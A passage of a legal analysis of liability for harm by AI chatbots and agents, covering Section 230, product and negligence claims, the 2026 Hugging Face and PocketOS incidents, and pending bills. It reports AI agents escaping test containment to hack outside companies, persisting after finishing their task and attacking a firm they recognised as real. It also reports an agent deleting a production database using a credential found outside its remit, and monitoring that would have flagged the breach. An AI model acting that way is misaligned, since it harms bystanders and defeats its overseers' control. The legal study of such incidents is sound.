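Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", so a discussion forum is not usually liable for its users' posts. Conway did not discuss Section 230 in *Garcia*, and whether it protects chatbot companies is still an open question.

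Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. A company whose model writes a sentence appears to fit that definition. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much in a 2023 oral argument about YouTube, saying that AI-written poetry would go beyond choosing among other people's content. The best counterargument is that a model recombines text that other people wrote, and sometimes just quotes or summarizes it. This argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats a claim from a particular web page, and very weak when it talks to a teenager in its own words.

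A company that uses Section 230 as a defense may also weaken its First Amendment argument, because it has to attribute the words to someone else, while its strongest free speech defense is that the words are its own. Goldman noticed that the *Garcia* defendants avoided this problem by relying on the rights of listeners, which left open who was speaking.

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design, which has worked against social media companies. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 defense and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). According to National Law Review, the defense is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies. It should be weaker still for AI agents that take actions, because an action such as deleting a clinic's records is not publishing, though an agent that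 passes on a false product review might get some protection.

### Few suits with high stakes

Lawyers can find and settle website suits cheaply. A family suing over a death needs engineers to explain the chatbot's design and psychiatrists to show that the chatbot, not an existing illness, caused the harm. If a lawyer pays $400,000 for experts out of a one-third share of the award, the award must reach $1.2 million just to cover them. Even the $100,000 that Bagenstos thought might attract lawyers to disability cases would not be nearly enough here. Someone who spends a week in the hospital after following a chatbot's advice may be unable to find a lawyer, even with a good claim.

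This explains why there were twelve coordinated ChatGPT cases in February 2026, compared with 3,117 federal website suits in 2025. The gap may shrink, because coordination lets plaintiffs share documents and experts, which makes each later case cheaper. California already has more than 3,300 similar suits against social media companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial* (2026). More suits will not necessarily bring clearer law, because defendants may settle. The second of the Los Angeles social media trials ended during jury selection that fall, when Meta and then Snap settled (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

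High stakes do give companies a reason to pay for real changes. After the suits began, Character Technologies added parental controls and later barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. But the ban may be the cheapest way to avoid the most sympathetic plaintiffs, and it leaves the design unchanged for adults, who account for three of the five deaths in the first eight ChatGPT cases.

Product liability gives developers of AI agents much more reason to guard against physical injury than against financial loss. A developer has good reason to test an agent that handles medication, but less reason to protect a bookkeeper's files unless customers demand it in their contracts. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would make AI systems products under federal law.

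The design test encourages useful precautions, such as recoverable deletion and limited permissions, because experts can demonstrate them to a jury. The rules of evidence are less consistently helpful. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, so a company can add a safeguard without strengthening the case against it. California's state courts, which have most of the ChatGPT cases, do allow such evidence in strict liability suits. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass producer would not risk many more suits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one. That is probably right for a company with millions of users, but a small developer facing its first suit might well wait until the case is over to add a safeguard.

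## AI agents that broke into companies in 2026

The families who sued over chatbots blamed products that their relatives had used. In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of companies that were not using them and did not know a test was under way. That spring, a coding agent also destroyed a database belonging to a company that was using it. A company that uses an agent has different legal claims from one that does not, and so far hardly anyone has brought either kind.

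### What the developers disclosed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in.

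OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline and searched outside systems for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Most of them already had the right answer but kept going, in many cases because they had reasoned in writing that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

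The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left one open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

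Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The PocketOS incident did not happen during a test. In late April, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent ran into a login problem, found a working credential in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the credential allowed deletion and the cloud platform did not ask anyone to confirm.

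### One suit and several subpoenas

As of early December 2026, neither PocketOS nor any of the companies whose systems an AI agent entered appears to have sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The two companies also worked together on the investigation.

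Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that no agent had hacked, filed the first suit on September 29, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face hack, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to prevent a repeat and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

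The advocacy group suing OpenAI argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A judge may first ask whether the group can sue. California's computer access law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and its unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Hugging Face could meet either test more easily than the group could.

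State attorneys general do not have that problem. Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). It relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Subpoenas OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack Investigation* (2026). California served a subpoena around the start of October, a day after reports of a wider FTC probe (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

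Consumer protection laws do not easily apply to the break-in, because the victim was a business and OpenAI had not sold it anything misleading. Investigators may have a stronger case if the subpoenas produce records that contradict OpenAI's public statements about safety.

### The intent gap

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, thinks, based on OpenAI's own account, that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have broken federal law. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, punishes intentional access, and an article on Mondaq points out that "no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face."

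In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this using the Act's clause on reckless damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it any link to outside networks. But the clause covers only a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so a prosecutor would still have to show that someone meant to get in.

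Their best precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), has the same limit. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had set their models to attack practice targets.

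OpenAI's knowledge is a better argument for liability than its recklessness. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Courts sometimes combine what different employees know, as the First Circuit did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Doing so here could show that OpenAI knew its agents might get online, but not that anyone wanted them inside Hugging Face. The argument would be stronger against a developer that knew its agents were entering other companies' systems and reran the same test unchanged, because the law often treats people as intending results they know are practically certain.

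In June 2026 President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but an executive order cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be an offense.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that the gap extends to civil liability, so an AI system can do something that would be a crime if a human did it without anyone being liable. He seems right about criminal liability for the Hugging Face break-in. Whether he is right about civil liability depends mostly on negligence, which does not require intent.

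### Negligence and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's own report contains much of the evidence that Hugging Face would need to prove carelessness. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its production safeguards could cut a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

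A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost OpenAI $200,000, and a break-in would cost other companies $20 million. If the chance of a break-in is 2 percent, the expected loss is $400,000 and skipping the monitoring is careless, but at half a percent the expected loss is $100,000 and skipping it is defensible. The late-May sighting matters because a company that has seen an agent get online should raise its estimate of that chance.

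Anthropic would also have trouble defending its conduct. Its July report lists checks on internet access and real-time monitoring as steps that could have prevented the incidents, and TechSpot quotes the company admitting a "failure of operational security". Foreseeability is harder to prove for the January case than for anything after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, after which no developer could plausibly call such an escape unthinkable.

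A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). A company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it is liable for its own, such as failing to check the contractor's work. If a California court found both companies careless, each could owe the victim's full economic loss, and the two would then divide the cost.

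The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards. Without such standards, a jury would have to decide from expert testimony how carefully a reasonable laboratory would isolate a model.

Damages may be the hardest part. Hugging Face probably lost mostly staff time, investigators' fees and the secrecy of some data. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured the plaintiffs or damaged their property. Hugging Face would answer that the agents altered its own servers, which distinguishes it from a shop that lost customers. But like the clinic with the deleted records, it would face doubt over whether data counts as property.

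Herbosch's confidence in existing tort law holds up fairly well on these facts. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from people exposed to one without their knowledge, like a hospital patient. Hugging Face was in the second group, and negligence law can protect it if courts allow recovery for its kind of loss. But negligence law cannot make a developer pay if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

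### PocketOS and its contracts

PocketOS might claim that Cursor should have required confirmation before any deletion. Cursor could reply that PocketOS left a powerful credential where the agent could find it, that the cloud platform carried out the command, and that Anthropic trained the model. Each reply could reduce what Cursor owes.

The contract is a bigger obstacle because, as with the clinic, a liability cap and the economic loss rule would probably limit what PocketOS could recover. Gross negligence might defeat the cap, as it may for accessiBe's customers in New York, but nothing has come out about Cursor that resembles those customers' allegation about internal testers.

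PocketOS's customers had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic, so no liability cap binds them. But a rental business that lost its bookings suffered a purely financial loss, the kind the gas leak ruling excluded. The business would probably have to sue PocketOS, a small company that was also a victim.

So a stranger has the better claim in principle, but a customer is better able to protect itself in advance. A large customer can negotiate a higher liability cap or insist on recoverable backups, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

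### An employee who is not a person

If a security firm sent an employee to test one company's defenses and the employee attacked a different company with a similar name, the firm would probably have to pay. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit while doing their jobs, even if they told the employees to be careful. Something very similar happened in one of Anthropic's cases, where a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model's written reasoning identified the company as real, but the attack continued.

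Vicarious liability does not apply to Anthropic in that case because the model is software, which cannot commit a tort, so there is no wrongdoer whose liability the law can pass on. This is the strongest support for Weil's argument, since replacing an employee with an AI agent would remove a form of liability that applies even when the employer was not careless.

Desai and Riedl would close the gap with technical measures rather than by applying agency law to software. They treat that law as a list of harms to avoid and look for ways to prevent them, above all in the interfaces agents use to reach other systems. The PocketOS case supports this approach, because an interface that required a second confirmation would probably have saved the database. The OpenAI break-in is a harder case for it, because the agents got around the technical limits meant to contain them.

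They also want developers to train agents to respect the duty of loyalty that a legal agent owes a principal. That would help a shopper whose agent favors certain retailers, but it would do little for Hugging Face, because the duty is owed only to the principal and the agents' fault was pursuing their assigned goal too hard. A rule that protects bystanders would have to specify when an agent should give up. OpenAI now says it is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

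FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the comparison with employees. Brinsa reports that in September he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said audit trails had shown that supposedly uncontrolled systems were doing what they had been told. His warning against letting companies blame their software is sensible, but his description is too simple for these events, because PocketOS's agent broke its written rules and OpenAI's agents did things no one had asked for.

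### Strict liability

People who carry out certain activities are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they are. The standard example is blasting with explosives. The Restatement (Third) of Torts limits this rule to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Running hacking tests on models without safeguards is uncommon. But stolen data is not physical harm, which would probably defeat Hugging Face's strict liability claim at once. Evidence that monitors or better isolation would have prevented the break-in would help Hugging Face prove negligence, but it would weaken the strict liability claim, which rests on the argument that care is not enough. Judge Posner used this reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), where he refused to apply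 strict liability to a chemical leak from a rail car because careful maintenance could have prevented it.

Weil favors strict liability for the most capable AI systems because he thinks even careful developers don't yet know how to make them safe. Anthropic's later assessment gives him some support. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehavior this severe, and it calls alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, "unsettled science". Still, Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. The 2026 break-ins were mostly failures of ordinary containment. Weil's argument would be strongest if a developer had isolated its model well and the model still got out and disabled a hospital's equipment.

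*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), in *Harvard Magazine*, describes a related proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that borrows from medieval English animal law. The article compares a risky system under an identifiable owner's control to a pit bull, whose owner is responsible for it, and a risky system that nobody controls to a wolf. Farrar treats the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf problem, but OpenAI owned the models and the computers they ran on, so the case looks more like a pit bull that escaped its owner.

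| Legal route | Hugging Face against OpenAI | PocketOS against its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law | Stalls because no person meant to enter | Stalls because no person meant to delete the data |
| Negligence | Strong on carelessness, uncertain on damages | Weakened by its own mistakes and the economic loss rule |
| Vicarious liability | Stalls without a human wrongdoer | Stalls for the same reason |
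| Strict liability | Stalls without physical harm | Stalls for the same reason |
| Contract | Probably little help | Depends on the promises and any cap |

### Attributing intent to the company

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay for cases with no obvious wrongdoer. Gervais and Nay call an AI agent a "phantom agent" because it acts in the world but has no standing in law. They would not give it legal personhood, and would attribute its conduct to the people or companies behind it. Courts already infer human intent from behavior and assign intent to corporations, which have no minds.

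They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. A court would consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain what it did, and where it was used. OpenAI's agents went far beyond their task and persisted for days in a high-risk setting. But Hugging Face did not rely on them, and their detailed logs make them less opaque than most systems. On balance, the factors favor treating the break-in as intentional.

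Proving what a model was "trying" to do takes more than reading its logs. Anthropic first reported that Claude had treated its targets as part of a simulation, then concluded in September that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. Its researchers reran one model from points in the middle of the attack with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Such experiments could become unusually good evidence of functional intent, because no court can rerun a human defendant. But developers hold the models, so plaintiffs would need a court order to repeat the test.

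The proposal fits civil claims better than criminal ones. A judge applying the hacking law would have to find intent in a company whose staff had tried to keep the agents offline, and the rule of lenity favors the defendant. Tort law decides who should bear a loss, and it is fairer to place this one on the company that ran the test than on Hugging Face. Attribution would therefore close most of Weil's gap, but courts have not adopted it. California has stopped defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that rule does not establish intent.

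### Who can pay

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could pay for the break-ins disclosed so far, though a testing contractor might not be able to. The larger problem is the many small businesses that will run their own agents.

Suppose a five-person firm's agent could do $2 million of damage to another company's systems. A precaution costing $5,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of this from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. That would prevent an expected $18,000 of damage a year, so the firm should buy the precaution. But if the firm has only $150,000 to lose, the precaution saves it an expected $1,350 a year, and the owner has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

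Liability insurance can restore the incentive to take precautions if insurers charge less to firms that take them. Some insurers are instead excluding the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader one. Ordinary business liability policies already covered these losses poorly, because the standard form does not count electronic data as tangible property. Specialized cyber and technology policies are more likely to pay, unless they have their own AI exclusion.

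The phantom agent proposal could make this worse. California law forbids insurers to cover a loss caused by the insured's own willful act. If a court attributed an agent's intent to a small firm, the firm's insurer could argue that the act was willful and refuse to pay. The victim would then have a larger judgment but less money to collect. Courts could avoid this by using the attributed intent only to decide liability, not insurance coverage.

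Weil would require developers to carry insurance. He would also allow punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays for the disaster it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", the kind of event he has in mind. But California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so negligence alone would not be enough.

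Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. This is useful even apart from lawsuits, because writing down a risk requires thinking about it. The law gives developers less reason to search their old test logs for break-ins. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the break-ins, and they learned that they might have a claim only because Anthropic looked.

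## Laws and bills written for AI liability

Hugging Face and PocketOS both involve gaps in the law that a legislature could close with a few sentences. Congress has left open for about three decades whether Title III covers websites, which gives some reason to doubt that it will close these gaps soon.

### Why Congress never amended Title III

Business groups came closest to changing the law with the ADA Education and Reform Act, a notice-and-cure bill. Before suing, a disabled customer would have had to describe the barrier to the owner in writing, wait up to 60 days for a plan to fix it, and then allow up to 60 more for the work. The House passed the bill in February 2018 by 225 votes to 192. It died in the Senate after Tammy Duckworth, who uses a wheelchair, led a group of 43 senators who promised to oppose it, two more than a filibuster requires. The bill dealt with physical barriers,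 so it would have done little about website suits.

The Online Accessibility Act, introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, would have set a federal standard for business websites based on WCAG. Customers would have had to give 90 days' notice and then complain to the Justice Department before suing. Disability groups opposed the bill and preferred ones like H.R. 3417, which would affirm that Title III already covers websites.

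Plaintiffs and businesses could block each other's bills, and both could accept what the courts had given them. Plaintiffs had coverage and lawyers' fees in the states with the most lawsuits, while businesses faced no federal damages or binding standard. That probably explains the stalemate better than a lack of interest does.

AI liability may produce different alliances, because the most likely defendants are a few very large companies rather than the many small businesses with websites. Still, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists dozens of AI bills in Congress, and by August 3 only one had become law. That was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

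### California removes an excuse

States have moved faster. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A court may excuse a company when an independent person's unexpected act comes between the company's carelessness and an injury. A developer could try to present its own AI agent as that independent actor, so the argument was worth blocking. The Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be making roughly this argument about its chatbot.

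AB 316 still allows other defenses, such as those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer of the clinic's agent could not argue to a California jury that the agent deleted the backup on its own initiative, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted the mistake, or that the clinic should have kept a second backup. The same evidence can support both the forbidden argument and the permitted ones, so judges will have to watch closely how lawyers use it.

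The law also doesn't create a duty or supply any missing element of a claim. In the advocacy group's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own, but the group must still show that it has a right to sue. In the ChatGPT death cases, OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT is a service and that something else caused the deaths.

Another California law, SB 243, took effect the same day and works more like the older statutes that set damages per violation. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees. A plaintiffs' firm could check for a missing notice almost as easily as it scans a home page, and a company could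 add one as easily as a shop installs an accessibility widget. The suicide protocol matters more, but it is harder to test from outside.

### Colorado and Europe

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of AI used in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, drops the duty of care. It mainly requires deployers to tell people when an automated system contributed to a decision against them and to let them correct their data or ask for human review.

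Neither version of Colorado's law would have let Derek Mobley sue, and neither displaces the civil rights laws he is using. Colorado's retreat suggests that a new AI statute can be easier to weaken than an old general one. Legislators dropped the duty of care within about two years, whereas the Trump administration, which dislikes disparate impact claims, has not been able to remove them from Title VII.

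The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its member countries have until December 9, 2026, to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will cover products that come onto the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so companies sued under it cannot argue, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that their software is not one. A maker also remains responsible for defects that come from updates, or from what a system learns after sale, as long as the maker controls them.

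The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it is excessively difficult.

The directive's weak point is the limited range of harm it covers. It includes death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of data not used for work, but excludes purely financial losses and discrimination. A patient who received penicillin because an AI agent deleted an allergy record could recover. The clinic could not recover for its own files, nor could the woman with the $400 boots recover for her loss.

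### Five federal bills

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Rule | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Developers answer for defective AI as makers answer for defective products | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Developers must put reasonable limits on hacking | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | Developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
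| AI AGENT Act | Warner (D) | Large platforms must admit AI agents that users authorize, and the agents' providers must keep records | Introduced in July 2026 |
| RISE Act | Lummis (R) | Developers who disclose their AI's limits are immune from some suits | Introduced in 2025 |

None of the five appears to have reached a floor vote. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Dick Durbin and Cynthia Lummis, who lead two of the bills, are retiring from the Senate then.

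The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the broadest proposal, would make every AI system a product under federal law. It defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not treat an agent's surprising act as separate from the design. A plaintiff would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the woman with the boots could argue that a hard spending limit was a reasonable alternative design. The developer could not rely on terms of service that unreasonably limited its liability, and it would gain less by refusing to promise that its agent stays within budget. She could also recover her lawyer's fees.

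Companies may gain less from the bill. One heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue lists only attorneys general, "an individual" and classes of individuals. Elsewhere, the bill lists individuals and corporations as different kinds of "person". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. If courts read this bill the same way, Hugging Face and PocketOS could not sue under it. This looks like a drafting error that the sponsors could fix with a one-line amendment.

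A business that uses an AI agent only as its developer intended would be dismissed from the case once a solvent developer was a defendant. If the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the business could owe the full amount in its place. A florist using an agent from a failed startup might therefore owe damages for a flaw it had no way to find.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by the sponsors, the bill would apply to suits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. The ChatGPT cases already on file would continue under state law, but a family that had not yet sued could use the new act and would not have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. The family might still face the free speech defense that the *Garcia* settlement left unresolved,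 because an ordinary statute cannot override the First Amendment.

**AI Agent Accountability Act.** This bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the terms. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal charges and civil suits.

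This would close most of the intent gap in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability, so the dispute would mainly be about whether its controls were reasonable. The words "should have known" also mean that a developer could not protect itself by not testing its models.

The bill's criminal penalties will probably meet the most resistance. The reported test for developers is closer to ordinary carelessness than to recklessness, and American law seldom treats carelessness as a crime, although Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design. The penalties could not apply to the July break-in, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It is slightly unclear whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’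 actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it has, but a release from Hawley's office, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

**CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would go further, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

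The difference from negligence matters most for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. Suppose a hacking test still has a 0.5% chance of causing a $20 million break-in after the developer has taken those precautions, an expected loss of $100,000. Under negligence law the developer would not be liable for the break-in, so it would run the test even if the test were worth only $60,000. Under Trahan's rule it would be liable, so it would cancel the test or look for a safer way to run it.

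Trahan's strict liability rule would spare Hugging Face from having to prove how a careful laboratory behaves. But a developer who must pay for every incident has more reason to keep quiet about the ones nobody has noticed, so the rule would work better with a duty to report incidents.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed a narrower model bill. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Like AB 316, it would bar the defense that the model acted on its own. The break-ins of 2026 fall far below its thresholds, so it would not have helped their victims.

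**AI AGENT Act.** Senator Mark Warner's bill is mainly about access. A user could appoint an AI agent as an authorized representative, and large platforms would have to admit it on the same terms as the user. Senator Warner's office (2026) wants an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards to act in a "fiduciary-like manner". Davis Wright Tremaine lists the resulting duties, which users could not waive and which include following the user's instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping records that an auditor can check. These duties would directly address Lee's worry about shopping agents that favor retailers who pay the developer. Providers would register with the FTC, which would enforce the rules.

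FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that Warner's earlier draft would let a platform block an agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent. Amazon could not exclude a registered agent simply because it objected. But the bill might do little for Perplexity's Comet as it is now built, because it would give agents a separate way to access each platform and does not address agents that work through the user's own browser. To use that separate access, Perplexity would have to identify its agent, which it has declined to do on Amazon.

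Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authorized agent makes a mistake. The woman would get a good record of how her agent chose the $400 boots, but the bill would not determine who pays for them.

**RISE Act.** Lummis's bill would reduce liability by making a developer immune from suits over an AI system's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the system's known limitations and failure modes and keep the information current. Under the text on congress.wiki, developers who act recklessly or commit willful misconduct would not get the immunity.

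A patient injured because a doctor's AI tool overlooked an allergy could then usually sue only the doctor. Limiting liability to the doctor is defensible when a tool suggests a diagnosis, because the doctor is trained, licensed and able to check it, but it is much less convincing when an agent acts before anyone can check. The bill would not affect the cases over chatbot deaths, Amazon's dispute with Perplexity or, probably, the Workday case. It would reward developers for disclosing a known flaw even if they did not fix it.

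### The case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers the law as it stands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that a White House task force told developers on October 9 to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

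Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, defended part of this position to senators on September 30. He praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and named state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as grounds for civil claims. But he warned that an intent requirement could block hacking charges, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

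Other experts are more doubtful. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes changes to the law. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that the most important gaps concern model developers.

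The doubters are right about unintended break-ins and purely financial losses, where existing claims tend to stall. Bessent and Sacks have a stronger argument on physical injury, since *Garcia* survived a motion to dismiss under ordinary Florida law.

Their position is hard to reconcile with the administration's campaign against state AI laws. Most American tort law is state law, so a broad federal ban on state rules could remove some of the liability that Bessent wants to rely on.

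### Preemption and the new Congress

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The moratorium covered state rules on liability as well as design, according to PYMNTS. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

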